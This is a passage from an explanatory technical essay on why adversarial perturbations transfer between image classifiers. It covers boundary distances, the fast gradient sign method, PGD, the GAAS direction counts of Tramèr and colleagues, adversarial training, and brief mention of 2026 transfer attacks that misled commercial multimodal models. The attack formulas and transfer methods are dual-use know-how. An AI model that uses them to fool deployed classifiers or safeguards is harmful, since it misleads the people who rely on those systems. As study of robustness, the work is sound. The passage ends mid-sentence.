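# Why adversarial perturbations transfer between models: decision boundaries, shared directions and the size of adversarial subspaces

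## Decision boundaries, adversarial perturbations and what "size" can mean

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong label, although a person would give the same label as before. The usual example is a photograph with pixel changes too slight to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the effect in deep neural networks and reported that a perturbation computed on one network often fooled another with different settings or training data. This second effect, called transfer, matters for security because an attacker can compute a perturbation on their own model and then try it on a system whose internals they have never seen. Such attacks still worked on deployed systems in 2026. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026)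 misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 with perturbations computed on public CLIP models, which match images to text. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Many explanations of transfer are geometric. They concern where separately trained models place the boundaries between classes, and in how many directions a small perturbation can push an input across those boundaries.

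### The classifier, its boundary and the budget

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a score for each of K classes. The label is the class with the highest score. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, d is 150,528 for a colour image at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. It separates regions with different labels. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the geometric work, treats an adversarial perturbation as a vector that moves x from one region into another.

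Whether such a vector counts as small depends on the norm, the rule used to measure its length. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The budget, or radius, ε is the largest length allowed in the chosen norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both the norm and the radius in its definition of an adversarial example. Both are needed because the same perturbation can have very different lengths in different norms. If every value in a 224-by-224 colour image changes by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ length of about 0.03 but an ℓ2 length of about 12.

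The budget also stands in for human judgement, which the mathematics does not include. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose their set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity between images and leave better notions of similarity to later work.

The boundary distance, ρ, is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, measured either to the nearest point on the boundary or along a stated direction. A direction is adversarial if moving the input along it, within the budget, makes the model mislabel the input.

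### A two-class linear example

The simplest classifier has two classes and a single score, w·x + b, whose sign decides the label. Its boundary is the flat surface on which w·x + b = 0. A step r changes the score by w·r, and among all steps of one Euclidean length, a step parallel to the weight vector w changes it most. The nearest boundary point therefore lies along w, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set out:

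r = −((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w,  with length ρ = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score w·x + b is 20 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the distance to the boundary is ρ = 20/5 = 4 and the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). A step at angle θ to the shortest route reaches the boundary after a distance of ρ/cos θ. At 60 degrees that distance is 8, and at 90 degrees the step never reaches the boundary. A different norm changes both the distance and the best direction. Under ℓ∞, the distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 20/7 or about 2.9, and the best step moves every coordinate by that amount.

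Real images are vulnerable because they have many dimensions, an effect that a two-dimensional example can't show. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a linear model with d weights of average magnitude m. If a perturbation changes every coordinate by ε, each in the direction that helps the attack, the score moves by εmd. This movement grows with the number of coordinates, even though no coordinate changes by more than ε.

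A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with w, so the boundary along it is roughly √d times as far away as the nearest boundary point, or 28 times as far on MNIST. Early measurements on networks are consistent with this. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's reading-group slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, report Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial digits with an average distortion of 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a larger distortion of 0.1 left it at 51%.

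### From the linear case to networks

Near any one input, a neural network's nonlinear scores can be approximated by a linear function, with the gradient in place of w. Most attacks use the gradient of the loss J(x, y), which training reduces. The loss is high when the model gives the true label y a low probability. The input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), lists how fast the loss changes with each of the d coordinates of x.

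The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, moves every coordinate by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the fast gradient sign method raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a small neural network. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker replaces the gradient's sign with the gradient divided by its length.

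The iterated version, projected gradient descent or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

Here Π returns the point to the nearest allowed input whenever a step has left the budget.

Both attacks fix a budget and try to raise the loss. DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, estimates ρ instead. It treats the network as linear at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The average perturbation it found was 0.2 to 0.3% of the image's length on two ImageNet networks of the time, and 11 to 20% on two MNIST networks. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, so these figures are upper limits on the true distance.

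### Source, target and transfer rate

An attacker computes a perturbation on the source model and then tries it on a separate target model. A shared adversarial direction is adversarial for both models at the same input. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), calls an attack white-box when the attacker has complete access to the target, including its parameters, and black-box when the attacker can only observe its outputs. Transfer is one way to mount a black-box attack.

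The transfer rate is the share of perturbations fooling the source model that also fool the target, counting only inputs that both models classify correctly before perturbation. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, adopted these restrictions so that a model's ordinary mistakes and an attack's failures on the source would not distort the result. If both models correctly label 900 test images, and the perturbations fool the source on 800 of them and the target on 600 of those 800, the transfer rate is 600/800, or 75%.

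The choice of denominator can change a finding greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on one network's adversarial examples. The classifier predicted the network's wrong class 54.6% of the time overall, and 84.6% of the time when only examples that both models misclassified were counted.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack needs a particular one. In Zhang and colleagues' test with 90 perturbed photographs of public figures, four commercial models failed to name the person shown in 84 to 96% of cases, but they named the attacker's chosen person in only 22 to 54%. These percentages are of all attempts, without the filter above. A direction that leads out of the correct class in both models is enough to explain untargeted transfer, but targeted transfer also requires that direction to lead into the same wrong class in both.

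Two further measurements compare models directly. Gradient alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients at the same input. The inter-boundary distance is the gap between the two models' boundaries along a given direction from a given input. For two linear classifiers that each have ρ = 4 and an alignment of 0.8, the shortest path to the source's boundary reaches it at distance 4 and, if extended, reaches the target's boundary at 4/0.8 = 5, so the inter-boundary distance is 1. A perturbation of length 4.5 in that direction fools only the source, while one of length 6 also fools the target. At an alignment of 0.5, the perturbation must be longer than 8 to transfer. At least in the linear case, a larger perturbation budget can therefore make up for lower alignment, and vice versa.

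### Pockets or regions

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but also "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies close to nearly every test image. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns the analogy into a toy classifier, which labels a number positive if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake, even though misclassified numbers lie arbitrarily close to every number. This shows that high accuracy and extreme vulnerability can coexist. The paper objects, however, that the analogy doesn't explain why a trained network would follow such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues offered only the high non-linearity of deep networks as an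 explanation.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the opposite view. If a network behaves almost linearly, a large enough perturbation in any direction with a positive dot product with the loss gradient will cause an error, so adversarial inputs fill broad, contiguous regions. When they perturbed an image of one digit along the sign-gradient direction, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. They also thought that pockets made transfer very hard to explain, since separately trained models would have to err at the same precise locations. If the regions are broad, two models can have somewhat different boundaries and still misclassify most of the same inputs.

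Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested whether adversarial images are isolated points by adding random noise to them. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and drew 100 noisy copies of each image at every noise level. Only noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation drove the images completely out of the wrong class, so they were not isolated points. The regions around clean images were even more stable. The test is stronger evidence against isolated points than against thin slabs, because random noise moves an image only a little in any one direction. Clean images, for example, withstand strong noise even though a boundary is close by.

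The regions have held up better than the linear explanation offered for them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measures exactly where a network's linear pieces begin and end along a line through an input. The input and its adversarial example lay on different pieces, and the fast-gradient direction crossed more pieces than a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. It does refute the strict version, in which one linear piece covers the whole path, but counting pieces doesn't show how much the slope changes between them, and many pieces with similar slopes make a nearly straight line. Mądry and colleagues report a result that is harder to reconcile with linearity. Some of the adversarial perturbations they found had a negative dot product with the loss gradient at the input, so a linear approximation there predicts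 that these perturbations lower the loss.

### Why "dimension" needs care

Taken literally, the dimension of an adversarial region is the full input dimension d for any network with continuous scores, which is 784 on MNIST. Suppose that at some point x′ a wrong class beats the correct one by a margin m greater than zero. Because the scores are continuous, there is a radius within which neither score changes by as much as m/2, so every point in the ball of that radius around x′ is also misclassified. If the gap between the two scores changes by at most L per unit of distance, the misclassified ball has a radius of at least m/L. The ball extends in all d dimensions, and so does the part of it inside the perturbation budget, even if x′ lies at the budget's edge.

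The argument also rules out the literal rational-number picture, because the rationals contain no ball. It doesn't show how thick the region is, since a sliver and a half-space have the same dimension. Published figures for the dimension of adversarial regions must therefore refer to something else. The word "subspace" is also used in different ways. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) uses "adversarial subspace" for a connected region around an adversarial example. In work on transfer, the term usually means the linear span of several adversarial directions at one input, in which most perturbations of the stated length also fool the model. However, for a two-class linear model, at most half of any span can be adversarial, because if r crosses the boundary then −r moves away from it.

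The table lists five quantities that should be kept separate. Its last column gives their values for a single linear classifier with d = 784 and an ℓ2 budget just above 2ρ.

| Quantity | What it measures | Linear example |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal count (k) | Mutually perpendicular adversarial directions at one input within the budget | 4 |
| Pooled rank | Independent directions in a collection taken from many inputs | 1 |
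| Attacker's subspace | Fewest dimensions to which an attacker can confine perturbations and still succeed | 1 if chosen, about 196 if random |
| Dimension of a class region | Dimensions spanned by the set of all inputs with one label | 784 |
| Volume fraction | Share of the allowed perturbations that give a wrong label | Below 10⁻⁴² |

The orthogonal count is 4 because each direction must have a cosine of about 1/2 with the shortest route, and so a squared cosine of about 1/4, while the squared cosines of perpendicular directions with any one vector add up to at most 1. For real networks, Tramèr and colleagues estimated this count with GAAS, a method that builds perpendicular directions, each at an acute angle to the loss gradient.

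The pooled rank is 1 because the shortest route to the boundary runs along w at every input. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) considers the span of a model's gradients over many inputs and notes that for a linear classifier it is just this line. In a network built from linear pieces, each piece can contribute a different gradient, so the rank can be far higher. Neither a low pooled rank nor a small orthogonal count implies the other. A low pooled rank is more similar to the existence of a universal perturbation, a single perturbation that fools a model on most inputs.

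The attacker's subspace becomes informative only when the attacker must fix it before seeing the input, since a single known adversarial perturbation already spans a line that suffices. A random subspace with a quarter of the dimensions contains, on average, a quarter of the squared length of w, which doubles the distance to the boundary. Hence the 196 in the table. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found the same trade-off in trained networks. They ran PGD inside random subspaces on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet, and the success rate depended on

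ε · (dim V / d)^(1/q),  where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

for a subspace V and a budget in the ℓp norm with p above 1. Under ℓ2, an attacker with a quarter of the dimensions needs twice the budget. Under ℓ∞ the same attacker needs four times the budget. On an ImageNet network with an ℓ∞ budget, success fell substantially only once the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues stress that these are averages over random subspaces and that particular subspaces probably serve an attacker better.

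The dimension of a class region does not depend on a perturbation budget or a starting image. For continuous scores, the dimension in the strict sense is again d, which is uninformative. Work on perceptual manifolds, the sets of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with high confidence, therefore has to use an effective dimension, which reflects how far a region extends in each direction.

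Volume behaves differently from all of these. In the linear example, the misclassified part of the budget ball is a cap cut off halfway between the centre and the surface, and in 784 dimensions such a cap holds almost none of the ball's volume. An attacker can find it immediately by following the gradient, but will almost never find it by random sampling. A small adversarial volume can still contain regions of many different classes. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that each change the classification of more than a hundred different ImageNet photographs, sending every photograph to an arbitrarily chosen class. The paper uses a simple model to estimate the number of distinct high-confidence class regions around each image from the number of images that one perturbation can control. The estimate is roughly 10 to the power of a number in the hundreds.

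## The view that models share a large adversarial subspace

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues proposed that perturbations transfer because the adversarial directions around an input span a subspace with many dimensions. They argued that the more dimensions two models' adversarial subspaces have, the more likely the subspaces are to intersect substantially, and a perturbation in the intersection fools both models. Earlier work had shown that adversarial inputs form contiguous regions extending in at least two dimensions, but nobody had estimated the total number of dimensions. Tramèr and colleagues estimated it with the orthogonal count k, the number of mutually perpendicular adversarial directions at a single input.

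### How GAAS builds perpendicular directions

The Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace method (GAAS) counts adversarial directions by constructing many perpendicular directions, each aligned with the loss gradient just enough to change the label. It divides the gradient evenly among these directions instead of using the single best direction, which is the gradient itself if the model is nearly linear. Finding the best direction first and then searching perpendicular to it fails in such a model, because a small step perpendicular to the gradient leaves the loss almost unchanged.

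Let g be the input gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y), and suppose that the model mislabels x once the loss has risen by γ. To a first approximation, a perturbation r raises the loss by g·r. GAAS looks for as many perpendicular perturbations r₁, …, rₖ as possible, each with an ℓ2 length of at most ε and each with g·rᵢ ≥ γ. Lengthening a perturbation that meets the second condition only raises the loss further, so all of them can have length ε. Write rᵢ = εuᵢ, where uᵢ is a unit vector, and write ĝ for the unit vector g/‖g‖. The condition becomes

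ĝ·uᵢ ≥ α,  where α = γ/(ε‖g‖).

Here α is the smallest cosine a direction can have with the gradient and still succeed. Tramèr and colleagues print the ratio inverted, as ε‖g‖/γ, and say that the number of directions rises with γ and falls with ε. The derivation shows that the number instead falls with the required increase in loss, γ, and rises with the perturbation budget, ε. The follow-up paper *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) states the relation correctly.

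In d dimensions, the largest possible number of such directions is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. To see why there can't be more, use u₁, …, uₖ as the first k axes of a coordinate system. The coordinates of ĝ along these axes are ĝ·u₁, …, ĝ·uₖ. Since ĝ has length 1, the squares of all its d coordinates add up to 1, so the squares of these k coordinates add up to at most 1. This is Bessel's inequality. Each of the k squares is at least α², so kα² ≤ 1 and k ≤ 1/α². The limit of d applies because no more than d perpendicular directions fit into d dimensions.

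The following construction reaches this maximum. The first k coordinate axes e₁, …, eₖ have a diagonal z = (e₁ + … + eₖ)/√k, which has length 1 and an inner product of 1/√k with each axis. Rotating the whole space so that z lands on ĝ preserves lengths and angles, so the rotated axes are still perpendicular unit vectors, and each has an inner product of 1/√k with ĝ. Because k is at most 1/α², this inner product is at least α, as required. For k = 3, the directions point along the three edges that meet at the corner of a cube, and the gradient points along the cube's main diagonal, about 55 degrees from each edge. For k = 44, each direction is about 81 degrees from the gradient, which is nearly perpendicular.

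The value of γ that changes the label is usually unknown, so Tramèr and colleagues try several. For each value, they test the directions given by the linear approximation on the network itself, and they keep the value that produces the most misclassifications. The formula gives a strict maximum for a linear loss, but on a real network GAAS can miss directions in which the boundary curves toward the input. Tramèr and colleagues also clip the perturbed pixels to the valid range. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues found in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) that after this clipping the directions are no longer orthogonal.

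### The count as a ratio of budget to distance

Substituting for α gives k = ⌊(ε‖g‖/γ)²⌋, up to the limit of d. The quantity γ/‖g‖ is the distance one has to move along the gradient to raise the linearised loss by γ. In this approximation it is the boundary distance ρ, so

k = ⌊(ε/ρ)²⌋.

With a budget of ε = 5 and a boundary distance of ρ = 0.75, the ratio is 6.67, its square is 44.4, and k, the number of adversarial directions, is 44. Doubling the budget to 10 raises k to 177, and halving it to 2.5 lowers k to 11. At a budget of 21, k would reach 784, the full dimension of MNIST. The boundary is the same flat surface in all four cases, so a count of 44 reflects how far the budget exceeds the boundary distance and means little unless the budget is stated with it.

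Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues also consider the word "subspace" imprecise. A true subspace contains the zero vector, but a zero perturbation changes nothing and so can't be adversarial. They prefer to call the set of adversarial perturbations a cone, whose dimension varies with ε.

An attacker confined to a random subspace needs about d/k dimensions, so this measure of size also depends on the ratio of budget to distance. The trade-off that Godfrey and colleagues measured in trained networks supports this reading of both numbers.

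Tramèr and colleagues left open how to build the directions for an ℓ∞ budget, where each coordinate can change by up to ε. In a follow-up, they built them from regular Hadamard matrices, which are k × k tables of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows that each add up to √k. For k = 4, the rows can be (−1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1). Each direction is one row repeated across all the pixels and multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the sign of the gradient. Each of the four directions therefore agrees with the gradient's sign on three quarters of the pixels. For k = 100, the share is 55%. After the pixels are randomly shuffled, each direction is expected to raise the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₁/√k, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The number of directions again grows with the square of the budget.

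### Counts on MNIST, DREBIN and ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues first applied GAAS to two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, using the shallower one as the source. They limited perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 5, the same norm as changing every pixel by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions per input that fooled the source, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable inputs. An average of 24.87 directions per input also fooled the target. The often-quoted statement that transferable adversarial examples span about 25 dimensions comes from this result.

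Far fewer directions transferred between two convolutional networks, the usual type for images. The source model had 15.18 adversarial directions on average, and only 2.24 of them transferred. The table also shows results for two other search methods that Tramèr and colleagues tried. Its third column gives the transfer rate when each method searches for a single direction.

| Networks | Search method | Transfer rate, one direction | Directions on source | Directions that transfer |
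|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Second-order | 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected | Convex optimisation | 17% | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | GAAS | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | GAAS | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The second-order search adds the curvature of the loss to the linear approximation, finds the best perturbation, and then looks for the best one perpendicular to it. In networks made of linear pieces the curvature is zero or undefined almost everywhere, so Tramèr and colleagues used a smooth activation function in the source model. Even then the curvature terms were small. The best perturbation was almost parallel to the gradient, and the best one perpendicular to it was not adversarial. This count of 1 is expected from a greedy search on a nearly linear model. GAAS found 44 directions under the same budget, so the number depends strongly on the search method.

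Convex optimisation searches only the region around the input where the network is exactly linear. It found an adversarial example for 93% of test inputs and 47 perpendicular directions for the most vulnerable one, but these transferred badly: for 70% of inputs, none of the directions that fooled the source fooled the target. Tramèr and colleagues note that this method may find smaller perturbations than the gradient methods do, and a perturbation that barely crosses the source's boundary is unlikely to cross a target boundary that lies slightly further out. On the deeper fully connected network, the method found no solution for any tested input, although the fast gradient sign method always succeeded, so the adversarial inputs must have been outside the linear region that contains the original image.

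GAAS directions have a similar weakness. Between the fully connected networks, a single step along the gradient transferred in 94% of cases, but only 56% of the perpendicular GAAS directions did. For the convolutional pair, the figures were 69% and 15%. The way the directions are constructed helps to explain the drop. The k directions add up to √k times ĝ, the source's unit gradient, so if the two models' gradients have a cosine of c, the directions' average cosine with the target's gradient is c/√k. Each direction's cosine with the source's gradient is 1/√k, which is only just enough to reach the source's boundary when k is at its maximum. At that k, if the two boundaries are equally far from the input, the average direction falls short of the target's boundary whenever c is below 1.

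Tramèr and colleagues also sampled random perturbations of length 5 from the span of these directions. For the fully connected networks, 99% of the perturbations fooled the source model and 89% fooled the target. For the convolutional networks, 80% fooled the source and 63% fooled the target. The researchers took this as evidence that the directions span a dense space of adversarial inputs.

A linear model would not produce such high rates if the sampling covered the span evenly. At most half of the span could be adversarial, and with k = 44 only about one in six random vectors would align with the gradient closely enough to cross the boundary. The networks may be far from linear at this distance, or the sampling may have favoured mixtures with positive weights. Such mixtures typically have a cosine of 0.7 to 0.9 with the gradient, compared with 0.15 for each of the original 44 directions,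 so they are close to ordinary gradient attacks. The rates on the targets, 89% and 63%, are also close to the single-direction transfer rates of 94% and 69%. If the sampling did favour such mixtures, the samples add less evidence for a dense subspace than they first seem to.

The other dataset in the study, DREBIN, contains Android apps labelled as malicious or harmless. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 1,000 features that are each either present or absent, which rules out the small rotations that GAAS relies on. They ranked the features by their influence on the network's output and sorted the most influential ones into groups of up to ten. No two groups share a feature, so the perturbations made by flipping each group are perpendicular to one another. The method fooled the source model on 89% of inputs. On average, 42 groups fooled the source, and 22 of these also fooled the target.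 Flipping ten random features did not increase the error rate. These counts are similar to the MNIST ones and do not depend on clipping, but Tramèr and colleagues did not check that the altered apps would still be malicious.

In the follow-up, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues counted adversarial directions on ImageNet. They searched for up to 100 directions around each of 500 photographs, with ℓ∞ perturbation limits of 4/256 to 16/256. On a standard Inception v3 network, they found more than 50 directions for 30% of the photographs, so high counts are not peculiar to small images. However, they counted directions for each model separately and did not measure how many two models shared. The evidence from GAAS on shared directions is still limited to two pairs of small MNIST networks, which gave very different results.

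Tramèr and colleagues call 25 dimensions a large number, since the fast gradient method uses only one direction. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) considers "tens" of dimensions on MNIST very few compared with 784, which it gives as a reason to search only a small subspace during training. It uses the network's structure to identify such a subspace at each input. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in this subspace reduced the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the part in a random subspace of the same dimension reduced it only to 25.42%.

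### Does a higher count make overlap more likely?

Two randomly oriented linear subspaces intersect only at the zero vector unless their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. MNIST inputs have 784 dimensions, far more than the combined 88 of two 44-dimensional subspaces. To share 25 dimensions by chance, each subspace would need about 405. If adversarial subspaces were linear and the models unrelated, raising the number of dimensions in each subspace from 15 to 44 would not change the overlap.

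The conclusion changes if the adversarial directions form a cone. *Living on the edge* (2013), a paper on random geometry, proves that two randomly oriented cones are likely to overlap when their statistical dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space, and unlikely to overlap when the total is smaller. The statistical dimension measures a cone's size and equals the ordinary dimension when the cone is a linear subspace. For a linear classifier, the adversarial directions are those whose cosine with the gradient is at least ρ/ε, or about 1/√k. They form a round cone with a statistical dimension of about d(1 − 1/k). On MNIST with k = 44 this is about 766, so the total for two such cones is about 1,532 and they are almost certain to overlap.

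For example, suppose two linear models have perpendicular gradients, and both have k = 44. A perturbation halfway between the two gradients has a cosine of 0.71 with each, far more than the 0.15 needed, so it fools both models. A larger k does make such an intersection more likely, as Tramèr and colleagues claim, but the intersection does not produce transfer. An attacker who knows only the source model will follow its gradient, which is perpendicular to the target's, and will never reach the target's boundary. Only an attacker with access to both models would find the shared direction. Tramèr and colleagues observed the same situation on a dataset they had altered to produce it, where fooling both models required combining two perturbations that did not transfer.

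Transfer requires that the directions an attacker finds on the source model also be adversarial for the target. On average, 24.87 of the 44.28 directions found were adversarial for both, although the search used only the source. Chance can't account for this, so the two networks must have learned related decision boundaries. The dimension of the subspace does not explain why the boundaries are related.

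*Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) makes the argument more precise. For each model, it takes the k directions in which a small change to the input alters the predicted probabilities most. If the source's and target's sets of directions overlap strongly, and the target is sensitive in all of its own k directions, then a random direction from the source's set will on average also change the target's predictions substantially. This conclusion follows from the overlap, not from the size of k. The paper derives the overlap from an assumption that models trained for the same task behave alike near the input.

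*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) describes a defence that penalises networks in an ensemble for having similar loss gradients, with the aim of shrinking the adversarial subspace they share. Ensembles trained this way resisted transferred attacks better. The shared-subspace view predicts this, but because the penalty acts on gradient alignment, the result doesn't show whether the improvement came from a smaller shared subspace or from less similar gradients.

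*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still uses the original argument, repeating the figure of 25 dimensions and the claim that subspaces of higher dimension are more likely to intersect. It concludes that testing a system against every possible transferred attack may be infeasible, since a tester would have to find all the intersecting subspaces. The difficulty is real, but the figure of 25 is weak evidence for it. That figure comes from one pair of fully connected MNIST networks, and the convolutional pair in the same study shared about two directions.

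### How far apart two models' boundaries lie

If perturbations in many directions fool both models, the two models' decision boundaries should lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by measuring where the boundaries lie along straight lines from each test input. They used a neural network and two simpler classical models, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), on both MNIST and DREBIN.

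They chose three directions from each input x:

- The legitimate direction leads to the nearest test input with a different label.
- The adversarial direction leads to an adversarial example computed on the source.
- The random direction leads to a randomly drawn input that the source puts in a different class from x.

They moved outward along each line in steps of 0.05 until the model's label changed. The distance covered is the boundary distance ρ in that direction, which they call the minimum distance. Repeating the search along the same line with a second model gives the inter-boundary distance.

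As expected, the boundary was closest in the adversarial direction. It was further away in random directions than in legitimate ones. For most pairs of models and most directions, the inter-boundary distance was smaller than the distance from the input to the source's boundary. With logistic regression on MNIST, for instance, the boundary was about 4 from the input in the legitimate direction, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary.

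Some of this closeness follows from accuracy alone. The line in the legitimate direction runs from an image of one class to an image of another, and a model that labels both correctly has to change its label somewhere between them. The boundaries of two accurate models therefore can't be farther apart along that line than its length. Accuracy sets no such limit in the adversarial direction, where a person would see no change of class, so the models' agreement there is more informative.

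For two neural networks on MNIST, the average minimum distance from an input to the source model's decision boundary, measured in the adversarial direction, was 1.64, and the average distance between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation of about 1.96 would therefore typically cross both boundaries, even when the target's is further away. The attack used a perturbation of length 5, which goes far past both. Tramèr and colleagues call this overshooting, and it explains why attackers do not need an exact copy of the target. The margin is wide, but these figures are averages, so they do not guarantee that any particular perturbation transfers.

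The linear formula fits these measurements only loosely. For a distance of ρ = 1.64 and ε = 5, k = ⌊(ε/ρ)²⌋ gives 9 directions, while GAAS found 44 on average. The GAAS source was a shallower network, so the two measurements are not strictly comparable. Averaging also raises the count, because k depends on the inverse square of the distance and the few inputs closest to the boundary contribute very large values. A distance of about 0.35, for example, gives a count above 200. The remaining difference may come from curvature, or from directions that lead into different wrong classes.

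The one clear exception was that inter-boundary distances in the adversarial direction were much larger when the SVM was the source. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is because they trained the SVM as a set of separate classifiers, each distinguishing one digit from all the others, which changes the problem that the attack solves. They also used a different attack on the SVM than on the other two models, so the larger distances could be due to the attack as much as the boundary. Either way, boundaries that are close in most directions can still be far apart in the direction an attacker chooses.

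Overshooting the source model's boundary does not always improve transfer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), the attacker optimises one perturbation to move 20 images from one class into a chosen target class. Raising ε, the limit on the perturbation's size, made this attack stronger on the source model but did not improve its transfer to other image classifiers. This does not contradict the boundary measurements, which extend a perturbation along a fixed direction. With a larger ε, the optimiser can choose a different direction, which may depend on details of the source model that other models lack. The attack also had to reach the target class, whereas Tramèr and colleagues accepted any wrong class.

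### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to label them correctly. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the boundary measurements with an undefended network as the source and an adversarially trained one as the target. The average inter-boundary distance in the adversarial direction rose from 0.32 to 0.63. Adding the minimum distance of 1.64 gives 2.27, which is less than half the perturbation's length of 5. They concluded that adversarial training hardly moved the boundary and that attacks from undefended models would still transfer.

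The defended network nevertheless resisted attacks computed on itself. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which the boundary stays close to the input but the gradient no longer points toward it. Their follow-up tested the effect on ImageNet, using an Inception v3 network trained against one-step attacks. A one-step attack computed on this network caused errors on 26.6% of images, while one transferred from an undefended Inception v4 network caused errors on 36.3%. When the direct attack took a small random step before computing the gradient, it caused errors on 64.8%. Training had caused the loss to curve sharply near each image, so the gradient was misleading at the image itself but useful a short distance away.

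GAAS relies on the gradient at the image, so masking also affects its counts, and a count of zero doesn't prove that an input is safe. For budgets of 10/256 or more, it found no adversarial directions on this network for about 80% of the photographs, and at least 90 directions for most of the rest.

Later adversarial training, which uses stronger iterated attacks, does move the boundary. Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary point around CIFAR-10 images in a standard network and an adversarially trained one. With perturbations of length 0.5, the standard network classified none of the images correctly, while the adversarially trained network was still right on 65.4%. On MNIST, with perturbations of length 2, the standard network was right on 1.8% of images and the adversarially trained network on 69.0%. The 2017 finding about defended models therefore applies to the weaker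 training of its time. Large enough perturbations can still overcome the stronger training. At length 4, the adversarially trained MNIST network was right on only 0.6% of images, and the perturbations in the 2017 experiments had a length of 5.

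## The view that the training data fix the shared directions

The size of an adversarial subspace does not explain why two networks learn related boundaries. They may do so because both had to separate the same classes, which limits how their boundaries can be oriented. If the limits are tight enough, an attacker can find a shared adversarial direction from the data alone, without a source model.

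### Shifting inputs toward the other class's mean

Tramèr and colleagues tested this idea with a perturbation that uses no model at all. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average inputs of each class, and let δ be half the difference between them:

δ = ½(μ₊ − μ₋).

The class-mean shift moves an input by a length ε along the line between the means, toward the other class:

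r = −ε y δ/‖δ‖.

Every input in a class receives the same perturbation.

For a linear classifier, the length needed hardly depends on the model. Suppose the boundary w·x + b = 0 passes through the midpoint between the two means. The score at μ₊ is then w·δ, and a step of length t toward μ₋ lowers it by t(w·δ)/‖δ‖, so the score reaches zero at t = ‖δ‖ for any w that has a positive dot product with δ. A classifier whose weights point less directly along δ loses less score per unit of distance, but it starts with a lower score, and the two effects cancel.

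Other models first transform the input. Write such a model as f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ is a fixed feature map. In a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer. The class means also have a half-difference in feature space, D. The shift should fool the model if φ turns it into a sufficiently long shift along D toward the other class. To express this, Tramèr and colleagues split the change in the features into two parts:

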